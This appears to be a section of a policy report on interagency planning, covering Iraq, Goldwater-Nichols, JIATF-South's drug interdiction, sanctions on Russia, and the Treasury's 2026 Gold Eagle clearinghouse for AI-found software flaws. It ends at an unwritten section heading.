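The overlap between bodies probably did less harm than their shared assumption. If every department had carried out the 2011 strategy perfectly, Britain would have been well prepared for influenza but still short of contact tracers. Hallett warned of groupthink among advisers and officials, and closer coordination can make that worse if all the departments take their scenario from the same few experts. She therefore wanted outsiders to challenge the plans regularly, as well as simpler structures.

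### Would a better structure have changed the result?

The critics are right about some of the largest decisions on Iraq. Rumsfeld and his advisers listed 29 things that could go wrong, including sectarian violence and the failure to find weapons of mass destruction, and he shared the list with Bush and the rest of the National Security Council in October 2002. Prewar studies suggested that keeping order would take at least 300,000 troops, but the commander, General Tommy Franks, recommended about 160,000. When asked, Franks twice assured the president that law and order was covered. A joint planning staff would have given the same warnings to the same people. Powell later told SIGIR that Iraq was as much a problem of "process and personality" as of structure.

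The treatment of the Iraqi state is better evidence that the structure of planning mattered. In March 2003 Bush approved a light purge of Saddam Hussein's Ba'ath party, to keep experienced administrators in their jobs, and a plan to put Iraqi soldiers to work on reconstruction. That spring the Coalition Provisional Authority replaced Garner's office and, within weeks of its creation, ordered a much deeper purge and dissolved the army. SIGIR found that departments had not debated these orders enough and thought that fuller discussion might have changed them. No one can be sure, but the departments had considered both questions two months earlier and reached the opposite answers. The United States later spent more than half of its reconstruction money on building new security forces.

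The American planning for Iraq also allows a rough comparison of good and bad coordination. Officials from eight or more departments and agencies met weekly from September 2002 to prepare for hunger, refugees and chemical attacks. They sent a team to Central Command, gave the World Food Programme money for trucks and supplies, and worked with aid organisations on a list of hospitals and power plants that the air force should not bomb. This relief planning worked well because the president backed it and nobody disputed the aim, but the invasion did not lead to the mass flight and chemical attacks the officials feared. The same group also planned reconstruction, and assumed that Iraq would be secure. It asked for a briefing on public order but never received one, because the Pentagon insisted it had security under control.

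So a well-run committee prepared carefully for the wrong emergency. It also had no power to make one department disclose the assumption that the rest of the planning depended on, though a better structure could have fixed that. The Treasury, by contrast, worked mainly on its own task of keeping Iraq's currency and banks going, with help from Iraqi exiles and experts elsewhere in government, and largely succeeded. Separate planning does less harm when one department can do most of the job.

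In the British case it is hard to separate structure from decisions, because the prime minister's decisions were about structure. The Iraq Inquiry criticised the prime minister, Tony Blair, for failing to establish clear ministerial oversight, to insist on a plan that combined military and civilian work, or to test British aims against anything but the best case. The inquiry also blamed a lack of resources. Hardman's *How the UK messed up Iraq* quotes its finding that the British effort "never matched the scale of the challenge". A joint plan would not have supplied the missing reconstruction experts, but it might have shown ministers before the invasion that they had too few.

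The Institute for Government thinks Chilcot was rather optimistic about how much detailed planning is possible under such uncertainty. Blair defended himself on similar grounds, saying that only hindsight showed the aftermath to be the hard part. The inquiry rejected this and listed the warnings he had received from ministers, diplomats and his own chief of staff. The Institute's view and the inquiry's are compatible. Nobody in 2002 could have planned the response to an insurgency month by month, but a government that expected looting could have given its soldiers orders about it. As the junior partner, Britain could not have repaired the American plan, but it could have made its participation depend on a satisfactory one. The government never formally considered that option.

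Katrina is the strongest counterexample to the idea that a joint plan is enough. The National Response Plan assigned tasks across the whole federal government, but the response was still poor. WUTC reports that the White House blamed inexperienced managers and a lack of planning, discipline and leadership. Defenders of joint planning can argue, with some justification, that the document was too vague about triggers and command to count as a proper joint plan. But if they disqualify every plan that fails, their claim can't be tested. A safer conclusion is that a joint plan helps only if the people named in it know it and will use it in time.

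In 2007 the American ambassador to Iraq, Ryan Crocker, and the military commander, General David Petraeus, worked from a joint campaign plan, the kind of agreement that Garner had lacked. By late 2008 attacks had fallen to their lowest level since 2003, but political progress was slower. In September 2007 auditors found that the Iraqi government had met three of the eighteen benchmarks set by Congress, partly met four and missed eleven. The plan coincided with a large increase in American troops and a decision by many Sunni groups to fight al-Qaeda, so it does not fully explain the fall in violence. Separate planning does not fully explain the failures of 2003 either, because the country also had too few soldiers to keep order.

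## What did reforms of joint military and civilian planning achieve?

The armed services that dominated American planning for Iraq had once worked badly together. In April 1980 all four took part in an attempt to rescue American hostages from Tehran, but they had never rehearsed the whole mission together. Too many helicopters broke down for the mission to continue, and eight men died in the Iranian desert when a helicopter struck a transport plane as the force withdrew. Six years later Congress reorganised the Defense Department, and reformers have been asking ever since for similar reform across the whole government.

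### Goldwater-Nichols: one commander and a promotion rule

Before the reform, the heads of the services advised the president as a group, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, so any one of them could insist on wording that protected his own service. Regional commanders were formally in charge of operations, but each service kept strong control over its own units in the field.

The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 made the chairman of the Joint Chiefs the president's principal military adviser in his own right. Under the act, orders went from the president to the secretary of defence and then to a single commander, who directed units from every service. The service chiefs remained responsible for recruiting, training and equipping forces. The act also normally required officers to serve in a joint post, alongside the other services, before becoming a general or admiral. The services had tended to keep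 their best people away from joint staffs, but this requirement gave ambitious officers a reason to serve there.

Supporters of the act point to the invasion of Panama in 1989 and the Gulf War of 1991, when General Norman Schwarzkopf commanded American forces on land, at sea and in the air. Neither war isolates the act's effect, because the Pentagon had also spent heavily throughout the 1980s, and in the Gulf it had months to prepare against a much weaker army. Munsing and Lamb (2011), in *Joint Interagency Task Force–South*, estimate that the Defense Department needed about two decades to carry out the act.

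The act is still the basis of American military command, but it covers only the Defense Department. In 2003 General Franks had undisputed control of the forces that invaded Iraq, but that did not connect his war plan with the State Department's work on the aftermath. It may also have made postwar planning harder inside the Pentagon, since the Joint Staff could create a postwar task force but could not order Franks's headquarters to use it.

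### PDD-56: a written plan and a rehearsal

Bill Clinton tried to give civilian departments some of the military's planning habits. Langford (1999), in *Orchestrating Peace Operations*, links this to the October 1993 raid in Mogadishu, in which 18 American soldiers died after a relief mission in Somalia had turned into a hunt for a warlord. In the White House's *Managing Complex Contingency Operations* (1997), better known as Presidential Decision Directive 56 or PDD-56, Clinton told the secretaries of state, the treasury and defence, among others, how to handle civil wars and similar crises abroad.

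The administration explained the method in an unclassified white paper, *The Clinton Administration's Policy on Managing Complex Contingency Operations* (1997). A committee of officials from the departments would manage each operation day to day and write a political-military plan, with each official responsible for one part, such as policing or refugees. They would rehearse the plan together, if possible before the operation began, and afterwards review what had gone wrong. A rehearsal is an easy way to find gaps. For example, if the justice department plans to send police trainers in month six, the defence department can point out that its soldiers will leave in month four.

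Officials used the method only in part. According to Langford, by 1999 they had prepared plans for Bosnia, Eastern Slavonia (a region of Croatia), Kosovo and Central Africa, but only the Eastern Slavonia plan was even partly in action. In December 1999 the Washington Times reported on a study by the consulting firm A.B. Technologies, which found that departments had done little to set up the training the directive called for and had largely failed to collect lessons from one operation for use in the next.

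Clinton's directive on joint planning, PDD-56, fell out of use after he left office. George W. Bush's administration replaced Clinton's committees in 2001 and did not apply the directive to Iraq. Military and civilian officials did not rehearse together until four weeks before the war. Clinton's method was sound, but nobody's promotion or budget depended on following it, whereas an officer who ignored the joint-service rule in the Goldwater-Nichols Act risked never becoming a general.

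### Two reconstruction offices

After the invasion of Iraq, the American and British governments each created a civilian office to plan for the aftermath of wars. The State Department opened its Office of the Coordinator for Reconstruction and Stabilization in 2004. In December 2005 Bush signed National Security Presidential Directive 44 (NSPD-44), which replaced PDD-56 and made the secretary of state responsible for coordinating and leading reconstruction work across the government. The coordinator's office was to do this for the secretary by watching for countries at risk, writing plans with other departments and assembling civilians who could deploy.

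The office never had the means to do so. Congress rejected the administration's request for a $100 million emergency fund and instead let the Pentagon transfer up to that amount each year to the State Department. The office therefore depended on the goodwill of the department it most needed to influence. It also had little authority within the State Department, where regional bureaus and embassies kept control of policy towards Iraq and Afghanistan. Officials designed an elaborate system of joint teams for Washington, military headquarters and the field, but never used the full system in a major crisis. In 2011 the State Department turned the office into a bureau, which it abolished in its 2025 reorganisation.

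Britain's Foreign Office, Ministry of Defence and Department for International Development set up the Post-Conflict Reconstruction Unit as a joint office in 2004 and renamed it the Stabilisation Unit in 2007. Its staff came from all three departments, and it kept a roster of police officers, engineers and other civilians who were willing to work in dangerous places.

An early test was Helmand, the Afghan province to which British troops deployed in 2006. The unit helped military planners write a joint plan that concentrated soldiers and development money in a small area around the provincial capital. Under pressure from Afghan officials, commanders instead spread their troops among towns in the north, and the fighting left too few soldiers to secure the area in the plan. Unlike the planners for Iraq, the departments had agreed on a plan in advance, but the unit had no power to hold anyone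 to it when conditions changed.

The Stabilisation Unit kept its original form longer than its American counterpart did, partly because British ministers also kept a shared fund for conflict work. The Foreign Office absorbed the development department in 2020 and later folded the unit into its own conflict staff, now the Office for Conflict, Stabilisation and Mediation. The expertise survived, but the defence ministry lost its share in running the unit, which three departments had previously owned.

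### A power to assign tasks

The counterterrorism planning staff that Congress created in 2004 had a stronger legal position than either reconstruction office. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 had complained that agencies passed cases to one another with nobody in charge of their joint work against terrorism. Congress responded by passing the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which gave the National Counterterrorism Center a planning staff, later called the Directorate of Strategic Operational Planning.

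Under the act, the centre writes plans that combine diplomatic, financial, military and police work, and may assign roles and responsibilities to departments. It may not direct the operations that follow, because Congress wanted to leave the departments' own chains of command alone. Its director answers to the president on joint plans and to the Director of National Intelligence on intelligence matters.

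In 2006 Bush approved the directorate's first national plan, which divided the campaign against terrorism into several hundred tasks and named a department for each. On paper, this settled who was responsible. But departments could comply by listing what they were already doing, and the directorate couldn't move money from low-priority tasks to high-priority ones. Its planners came to work mostly in support of the National Security Council staff, who could at least invoke the president's authority. Nobody has isolated the plan's effect. The United States suffered no second attack on the scale of 2001, but better intelligence, aviation security and military action all contributed to that.

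### JIATF-South: from detection to arrest

The most successful American joint body began as a response to cocaine smuggling from Colombia. In 1987 the government tried the lead-department approach, putting the Customs Service in charge at land borders, the Coast Guard in charge at sea and both in charge of the air. This did little to stop agencies from duplicating work and competing with one another. The following year Congress gave the Defense Department the job of detecting and tracking smugglers but left arrests at sea to the Coast Guard, because American law bars soldiers from most police work.

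The first task force at Key West, Florida, was a military command that hosted a few civilians. No service would give up an admiral to run it, so a retired Coast Guard officer came back to lead it. Each day he had to tell the services which ships and aircraft he needed for the next 24 hours, then plan around whatever they could spare. Civilian agencies lent aircraft but could withdraw them during a mission. According to Munsing and Lamb, the task force still accounted for over half of the cocaine that law enforcement agencies seized between 1991 and 1993, though nobody had collected earlier figures for comparison.

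A 1994 national plan turned the command into a joint interagency task force, called JIATF-South since 2003. The plan made it the only body allowed to detect and track drug traffic in its area, so any agency that wanted to do that work had to go through Key West. It also gave the task force tactical control of the ships and aircraft that others lent it, meaning it could direct their movements during an operation while their owners kept command. These powers did not help at once. Customs at first filled only eight of its 22 posts, and for several years the task force stopped less cocaine than its predecessor had in 1992.

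Munsing and Lamb describe how control moves when a Navy ship with a Coast Guard detachment on board intercepts a smuggler.

| Stage | What happens | Who has tactical control of the ship |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) supplies a tip, and a Customs or Coast Guard aircraft finds and follows the boat | The task force |
| Approach | The ship closes in, and its crew ask the boat's master about nationality, cargo and destination | The task force |
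| Boarding | On reasonable suspicion of smuggling, the ship raises the Coast Guard's flag, and the detachment boards under an agreement with the boat's home country | A Coast Guard district headquarters in Florida or California |
| Custody | The detachment secures suspects and evidence while the State and Justice departments and the boat's home country settle jurisdiction | The same Coast Guard headquarters |
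| Return | The ship goes back to searching | The task force |

The Navy captain commands the ship throughout, and the Coast Guard supplies the legal power to arrest. Everyone knows in advance which event transfers control and to whom, so nobody has to negotiate it once smugglers are in sight. A 600-page manual defines terms such as "tactical control" for every participant, and staff revise it almost daily and publish it in several languages. The U.S. Coast Guard still describes the same division of labour, in which the task force detects and tracks smugglers until an interception is imminent.

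The area in which the task force has these powers also matters. Until 2003, a boundary in the Pacific separated its area from that of its sister organisation, JIATF-West, and smugglers repeatedly crossed it to escape pursuit. In one case, Guatemalan forces and the Key West task force were chasing a boat when it crossed the boundary. A JIATF-West ship refused to stand aside and seized 2.4 tons of cocaine. The Guatemalans felt cheated of a joint operation and withdrew from the partnership. The US government then moved the boundary far out into the Pacific.

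### Why the liaison officers matter

When Munsing and Lamb studied the task force, the four military services, nine agencies and eleven foreign countries contributed to it. Agencies send fairly senior liaison officers and let them commit the agency to an operation on the spot. "We never spoke to Washington," one leader of the task force recalled. Foreign officers can often commit their governments in the same way. Some of the liaison officers also hold senior posts in the task force.

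In return, the task force gives them a real say in its operations. If an operation might expose an informant, the agency that supplied the intelligence can block it, although a dispute can go to the director. Preparation is slow because leaders try to satisfy everyone and may have to attend several briefings on one operation. Once they approve an operation, the officers on watch direct ships and aircraft without consulting anybody. The committee system in Washington rarely distinguishes in this way between decisions that leave time for consensus and those that require command.

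Agencies keep lending people and equipment to the task force because they get more back than they put in. The DEA has informants but no navy, and the Navy can track smugglers but can't arrest them. The task force let its partners take public credit for seizures, and for years it had no press officer. It also supported the cases that followed, because arrested smugglers could trade information for shorter sentences, and that information led to more boats. Its leaders avoided written agreements about ships and aircraft because agencies promised less when asked for paperwork.

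Partners can still withdraw their ships when they need them elsewhere, as the Coast Guard did after Hurricane Katrina, so the task force can't plan far ahead. Newcomers take between nine months and two years to learn their jobs, and some military staff leave soon after. Long-serving civilians provide continuity, though a former intelligence director admitted that "you become part of the problem" after four years.

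### What the seizure figures measure

Munsing and Lamb report that the task force disrupted about 220 tons of cocaine in 2009, compared with 40 tons for the rest of the US government. "Disrupted" includes cocaine that smugglers threw overboard or otherwise lost, so the amount seized was smaller. They put the task force's share of worldwide cocaine interdiction at more than 40 per cent in one passage and roughly half in another.

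Their comparisons over time are better evidence of the effect of organisation. The task force had 20 aircraft and 12 ships available a day in 2003 but only eight of each in 2009, when it stopped over 30 per cent more cocaine. A larger flow of cocaine across the sea could explain that increase, but it would not explain why the share of tracked shipments that the task force stopped in its main areas rose from 59 per cent in 2000 to 87 per cent in 2004. The rate later fell, as smugglers sent out decoys and split their loads.

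More recent totals are much higher. *Cocaine interdiction record broken, and the year isn't over!* (Varner, 2025) reported 402.7 metric tons disrupted by 28 August 2025. Fox News (2025) later put the task force's total for the fiscal year at a million pounds, or about 450 metric tons. Varner was the task force's public affairs officer, and such announcements don't include how much cocaine got through. In October 2025, around the time the Coast Guard announced its own record, Donald Trump called three decades of interdiction at sea "totally ineffective" (Fortune, 2025).

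Trump's remark and the records can be reconciled, because a joint body can carry out its task very well even if the task does little to solve the underlying problem. Munsing and Lamb set out to judge how well the agencies worked together and did not assess the merits of the drug war. They accepted that most shipments would get through whatever the task force did, and that its success pushed smugglers towards Central America and Europe.

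Trump was defending military strikes on suspected drug boats, which could undermine the method. A crew killed at sea can't stand trial or become informants, and the Key West task force had built its operations on such informants. The military has also set up other task forces in the region. Seapower's *Southcom Establishes Joint Task Force Western Hemisphere* reported one of them in August 2026. How they will share the work with JIATF-South is unclear, but the older body does not seem to be closing. In February 2026, DVIDS's *Strong Industry Turnout for Major Navy Construction Project at NAS Key West* described plans to build it a new five-storey command centre.

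### How much does one success prove?

Munsing and Lamb reject three explanations that sceptics give for JIATF-South's success: drugs are a low priority in Washington, Key West is far from the capital, and the task force's directors happened to get on. Agencies fought over drug policy both before and after it became a national priority, other remote task forces have performed badly, and JIATF-South kept working well as its directors changed.

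Their best evidence is JIATF-West, which the government created at the same time for a similar purpose. It had no tactical control over other agencies' ships and aircraft. Its directors seldom stayed 18 months, and in one year it had four. Long-serving staff ignored them, and partner agencies took part mainly for the money. The comparison makes it hard to believe that a joint office and a shared mission are enough. The comparison is not a controlled experiment, though, because JIATF-West dealt mostly with heroin, across a different ocean and with different foreign partners.

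A more serious objection is that the mission is narrow. Everyone at Key West agrees on what counts as success and can see within days whether an operation achieved it. Munsing and Lamb reply that agencies with the same aim had failed to cooperate for years. That is true, but a shared aim may be necessary even if it is not enough. The departments that planned for postwar Iraq disagreed about how long the United States should stay, and no hand-over procedure would have resolved that disagreement.

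The attempts to copy JIATF-South fit this reading. Special operations forces studied it before forming interagency teams to find insurgent leaders in Iraq and Afghanistan, another hunt for identifiable targets. Munsing and Lamb credit those teams with dramatic results within a couple of years. US Southern Command, the military headquarters above JIATF-South, also reorganised to work better with civilian agencies, but it struggled with the far broader task of delivering relief after the 2010 earthquake in Haiti.

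Munsing and Lamb concede that a single case can't support general rules. They also relied heavily on interviews with people who had loved working at Key West, and published through a Defense Department university. But their history of the failed versions is persuasive, because the same agencies pursued the same drug in much the same waters and did better once the rules had changed. The case supports using joint bodies for well-defined tasks that agencies repeat often, but it is weaker evidence for using them in a one-time crisis whose aims are still disputed.

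### Why there is no civilian Goldwater-Nichols

The Project on National Security Reform tried to extend such teams to the whole government. Its head, James Locher, had helped write Goldwater-Nichols as a Senate aide, and Congress paid for much of the project's work. Its 2008 report, *Forging a New Shield*, argued that departments were strong in their own specialities but that only the overloaded White House could combine their work. The report proposed a "hierarchy of decentralized teams", whose leaders would have authority and resources for missions that crossed departments. It also recommended budgets for whole missions and congressional committees to oversee them.

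Barack Obama merged the staffs of the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council in 2009, a step towards the project's proposals, but neither he nor Congress adopted the general system of teams. Lamb had worked on the project, so the 2011 study of Key West also defended an idea that the government had recently passed over.

Differences from the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 help explain the outcome. That act rearranged authority within the Defense Department alone, under one secretary, and the armed services committees that wrote it could oversee the result. When departments disagree, only the president has authority over all of them. Congress also divides oversight and money by department, so a team that could shift funds from the Treasury to the State Department would take power from the committees that approved the money.

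Defenders of the existing system also have a constitutional argument. The Senate confirms cabinet secretaries, statutes give them their powers, and they have to explain to Congress how they use those powers. A team leader in the White House could overrule them on a mission without the same duty to testify, since presidents usually refuse to let their security advisers appear before committees. Congress could require Senate confirmation for team leaders, but each would then be another powerful official with a claim on the same staff, and a secretary could blame the team for whatever went wrong.

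This is a strong objection to a general power over departments, but a much weaker one to arrangements like the one at Key West. No secretary lost a legal power under that arrangement. The Navy kept command of its ships and the Coast Guard kept the power of arrest, while both accepted in advance that control would transfer at a certain point.

The promotion rule would be easier for civilian departments to write into law than to carry out. In 2007 Bush ordered departments to develop "national security professionals" with experience outside their home agency, but the programme never became as binding as the military rule. Civilian departments also have fewer people to spare for such postings. The intelligence agencies came closest, and began to require joint service for promotion to their senior ranks. Unlike the other civilian departments, they had a single director with legal authority to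 set such a rule for all of them.

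## How are finance ministries brought into security planning?

Treasury economists do not have to work alongside military planners to be promoted, and few would see a reason to do so. A finance ministry works mostly on taxes, budgets and borrowing, but in a security crisis it may also have to administer sanctions, deal with the banks and pay for other departments' actions. Security planners often ask for its help only after they have chosen a course of action.

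### Why finance ministries join late

Finance and security officials mostly sit on different committees. The US treasury secretary belongs to the National Security Council, but much economic policy goes through the National Economic Council, a separate White House body. The G7 group of rich democracies also holds separate meetings for foreign ministers and finance ministers. When a proposal concerns both sides, such as freezing a foreign bank's assets, each may leave it to the other.

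Finance ministries also have good reasons to keep their plans secret. If a country hears that its reserves may be frozen, it can move the money first. If depositors hear that officials are preparing for a bank's failure, they may withdraw their savings and cause it. Finance officials therefore show these plans to very few people, but a joint plan has to pass through several departments. Security departments also restrict what they share. An economist who could estimate what a sanction would do to the oil price may not be cleared to read the intelligence behind it, and an office with only a few cleared staff can't send one to every planning meeting.

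In most rich democracies, the law protects the central bank from ministers' instructions on interest rates, and often on much else. The central bank can exchange information with security departments and rehearse with them, but a finance minister can't promise that it will lend to banks or keep a payment system open overnight. Planners need the central bank's own agreement for that.

### Preparing sanctions on Russia

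The United States brought its Treasury into security planning early, in November 2021, after its intelligence agencies saw Russian forces gathering near Ukraine. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, asked Alexander Bick of the NSC staff to lead a planning group, known as the Tiger Team. Ellen Nakashima and Ashley Parker of the Washington Post reported in February 2022 that it included the departments of defence, state, energy, homeland security and the treasury, as well as USAID. The group wrote playbooks for events ranging from a cyberattack to a full invasion, and tested them in two tabletop exercises, one with cabinet secretaries.

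Daleep Singh coordinated the sanctions work from the White House. He was a deputy at both the National Security Council and the National Economic Council, so he could connect officials from both. Treasury staff studied which banks to target and how the damage might spread to Europe and the oil market, while the Commerce Department drafted export controls. Singh's main counterpart in Brussels was Bjoern Seibert, chief of staff to the president of the European Commission, who sounded out the EU's member governments.

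| Measure | Date | Preparation before the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| US freeze on the assets of VTB and three other Russian banks, and limits on Sberbank | 24 February 2022 | Drafted |
| US export controls on chips and other technology | 24 February | Drafted and discussed with allies |
| US exemption for energy payments | 24 February | Drafted |
| Removal of selected banks from SWIFT, the international payment-messaging network | Agreed on 26 February, EU list on 2 March | Discussed, but not agreed |
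| Freeze on the Russian central bank's reserves | Agreed on 26 February, US rules on 28 February | Not in the first-day package |
| EU ban on seaborne Russian crude oil, and the G7 price cap | 5 December | No agreed plan |

Ministers agreed the strongest financial measure against Russia, the freeze on its reserves, over one weekend and without a plan agreed in advance. Valentina Pop and colleagues at the Financial Times reported in April 2022 that Chrystia Freeland, Canada's finance minister, had sent Washington a written proposal after the invasion of Ukraine began. Janet Yellen, the US treasury secretary, hesitated over the details, and Mario Draghi, the Italian prime minister and a former central banker, phoned her to settle them. The freeze trapped about $300 billion. Russia had left that money where it could be frozen, so the lack of an agreed plan may have helped keep the measure secret.

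The planners were less successful in predicting the effects of the sanctions. Russia restricted the movement of capital, and the rouble recovered its prewar value by April 2022. High energy prices brought in record export earnings, partly because the sanctions exempted energy to protect European consumers. That month the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast that Russia's economy would shrink by 8.5 per cent in 2022, but Russia later reported a fall of only one or two per cent. The threat of sanctions had also failed to prevent the invasion.

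Even so, the preparation produced legal texts that several governments could issue within hours. Nothing comparable existed for Iraq in 2003, when the Treasury prepared well but mainly for its own task. The Russia planners also had more than three months of warning and one likely attacker, and planners facing an AI-enabled crisis may have neither.

### Economic plans for a Taiwan crisis

Sanctions on China would be much harder to prepare, because its economy is about ten times the size of Russia's. In a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council and the research firm Rhodium Group, *Sanctioning China in a Taiwan Crisis*, Charlie Vest and Agatha Kratz examined what the G7 might do if Beijing attacked or blockaded Taiwan. They estimated that sanctions on China's largest banks would put at least $3 trillion in trade and financial flows at risk, not counting China's currency reserves. They expected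 governments to prefer narrower measures unless there was a war, and found that talks among the G7 were still at an early stage.

In *On Day One* (Hoover Institution, 2024), Hugo Bromley and Eyck Freymann doubted that the United States could credibly threaten China with the sanctions it had used on Russia, because allies would struggle to bear the cost. They proposed that the United States and its allies move trade away from China in stages after an attack, and prepare in advance to calm markets.

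The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in 2022 that an interagency committee plan economic measures for every likely form of Chinese aggression against Taiwan. The committee would weigh the consequences of each option and tell Congress which legal powers were missing. It could settle in advance the kind of question that Yellen and Draghi had to settle by telephone, but more people would see the plans, which would increase the risk of a leak. Outsiders can't see how much of this work governments have done in secret.

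### When attackers hit a bank

Governments have more practice with cyberattacks on banks. In the United States, the Treasury is responsible for the security of the financial sector as a whole, but several other bodies have powers of their own.

| Body | What it does after a serious attack on a bank |
|---|---|
| The bank | Contains the damage and tells its federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that the incident is serious |
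| The bank's regulator | Judges whether it can operate safely, and can order changes |
| The Federal Reserve, the central bank | Keeps its payment systems running, and can lend to a sound bank that is short of cash |
| The Treasury | Brings the regulators together, assesses the risk to the sector and informs the White House |
| The cybersecurity agency CISA | Offers technical help and warns other sectors |
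| The FBI | Investigates and collects evidence |

These jobs can conflict. Investigators may want the infected servers left alone while the bank wants to rebuild them before markets open. Other banks also have to decide when it is safe to reconnect, and a regulator can't simply order them to trust the affected bank again. In November 2023, ransomware hit the American brokerage of ICBC, China's largest bank, and disrupted its settlement of trades in US government debt.

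The central bank may itself become the target. Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large instant payments, carried over $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026). Private alternatives can't handle all of that traffic. The banks, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve have worked for years on other ways to move money during a failure.

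In Britain, the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, share a procedure called the Authorities' Response Framework. Any of the three can use it to call the others together, and cybersecurity and police agencies can join them. This lets them meet before anyone knows whether the problem is a technical fault or an attack.

American banks may soon also have to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* describes a proposed rule that would set this deadline for companies in financial services and other critical sectors. The White House budget office began reviewing the final version on 1 October 2026. The rule would give CISA a fuller picture of incidents across sectors, but 72 hours is a long time if an AI system is moving from one bank to the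 next.

### The April meeting on Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* dates this to the day the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Newsmax's *Scott Bessent Warns Banks on AI Cyber Threat* (2026), citing the Financial Times, lists executives from Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo, who were already in Washington for an industry meeting. Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, also attended, but JPMorgan Chase's Jamie Dimon could not.

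Bessent later called the meeting "less dramatic" than it had seemed. He said its purpose was to make sure big institutions were ready for AI-driven threats, according to Fox News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent warns Americans about AI-driven bank account hacks*. By these accounts, the meeting was a warning rather than a joint plan. Secrecy was less of an obstacle than it would be with a stolen model, because Anthropic was announcing Mythos publicly.

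Warnings from banks helped to bring the Treasury into AI policy early. Mueller's sources say that Bessent took a more active role after financial institutions told him that advanced models could endanger the payment system. He then helped to shape the executive order on AI that Donald Trump issued on 2 June.

### What the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse does

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. Bessent told senators that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). The administration announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline.

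Suppose a power company uses an AI tool to scan its systems and finds a flaw in free software that thousands of other organisations also use. It can report the flaw to Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks that the flaw is real and removes duplicate reports. Engineers from government and industry then rank the confirmed flaws by urgency and help arrange patches to fix them. Gold Eagle is also meant to stop participants from scanning for the same flaws.

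Gold Eagle gives software suppliers, federal agencies and companies that operate critical systems confirmed information about flaws and advice on which to fix first, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. It isn't meant for reports of attacks in progress, which companies should make through the existing channels. It also can't order anyone to install a patch. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes it as mainly a coordination mechanism. Senator Mark Warner had told Bessent in June that a purely voluntary system would put the banks and national security at risk.

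At the launch, the White House (2026) said Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank reports. A senior official said the system for distributing them without leaks was still being built, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. By September, Wiley Rein described Gold Eagle as disclosing flaws through VINCE, the platform CISA already used for this work. The launch announcement gave no figures for flaws received or fixed, and in August the security specialist Katie Moussouris urged the government to record a baseline, without which nobody would know whether the clearinghouse had helped.

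She made that point in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) and warned that the Carnegie Mellon University centre handling the reports had too few analysts. Reports could wait weeks or months, while attackers with AI can turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes. A single store of unpatched flaws would also be very attractive to thieves.

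Companies need legal protection before they will share such information. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields them from some lawsuits and regulatory action, and a White House official told reporters that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without it. Congress had extended the act only to 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House had passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035, but in early November the Senate had not begun debating its own version.

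### The G7's planned exercises

The G7's finance ministers agreed in October 2026 to hold tabletop exercises on cyberattacks that use advanced AI. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, announced this in Bangkok during the IMF's annual meetings. The Indian Express reports that finance ministries and central banks will test whether their existing procedures work and revise their manuals accordingly. Private financial institutions may join, depending on the scenario.

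The G7's financial authorities had held joint exercises before, including in April 2024, so the new element is the kind of attack. The exercises could reveal, for example, that two central banks each expect the other to announce a payment failure. But the participants named so far are all financial bodies. If an attack on a bank also disables telephone networks, finance ministries will need to work with interior ministries and security agencies too.

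### Can a finance ministry lead beyond finance?

The Treasury's responsibility for Gold Eagle extends beyond banks to the software that runs hospitals and power stations. The practical case for this is that large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, and Bessent could bring bank and AI executives together quickly. CISA, the obvious alternative, had also lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director, according to Horizon.

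Critics argue that the government should have repaired CISA instead. Alex Stamos, a security executive, told Cybersecurity Dive that Congress had already given CISA the job of alerting companies to flaws. Moussouris added that researchers and software suppliers trust CISA and the Carnegie Mellon centre after decades of working with them, whereas the Treasury has no such relationships. This is the stronger argument for the technical work, because a voluntary system gets only the reports that people choose to send.

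In practice the departments divided the work. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* names the Treasury as the manager, but CISA said in August that it was helping to run the clearinghouse, and CISA's platform carries the reports. Under such an arrangement, a finance ministry can convene companies and press for money while specialists handle the flaws. The arrangement becomes harder to run when the departments disagree about priorities. If the same engineers had to choose whether to repair a payment system or hospital software first, the Treasury would know far more about the cost of delaying payments than about the danger to patients. An agreed rule for ranking danger to life against financial loss would help, as would a named person outside the Treasury to decide close cases.

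The Treasury also has its own systems to defend. In late November 2026, its financial crimes unit took some of them offline after an intruder gained access. *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told Congress a week later that his agency relies partly on the Treasury's cybersecurity resources. An attack on the Treasury could therefore weaken a bank regulator while the department is supposed to be coordinating help for others.

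## What do AI-enabled crises demand that existing plans lack?

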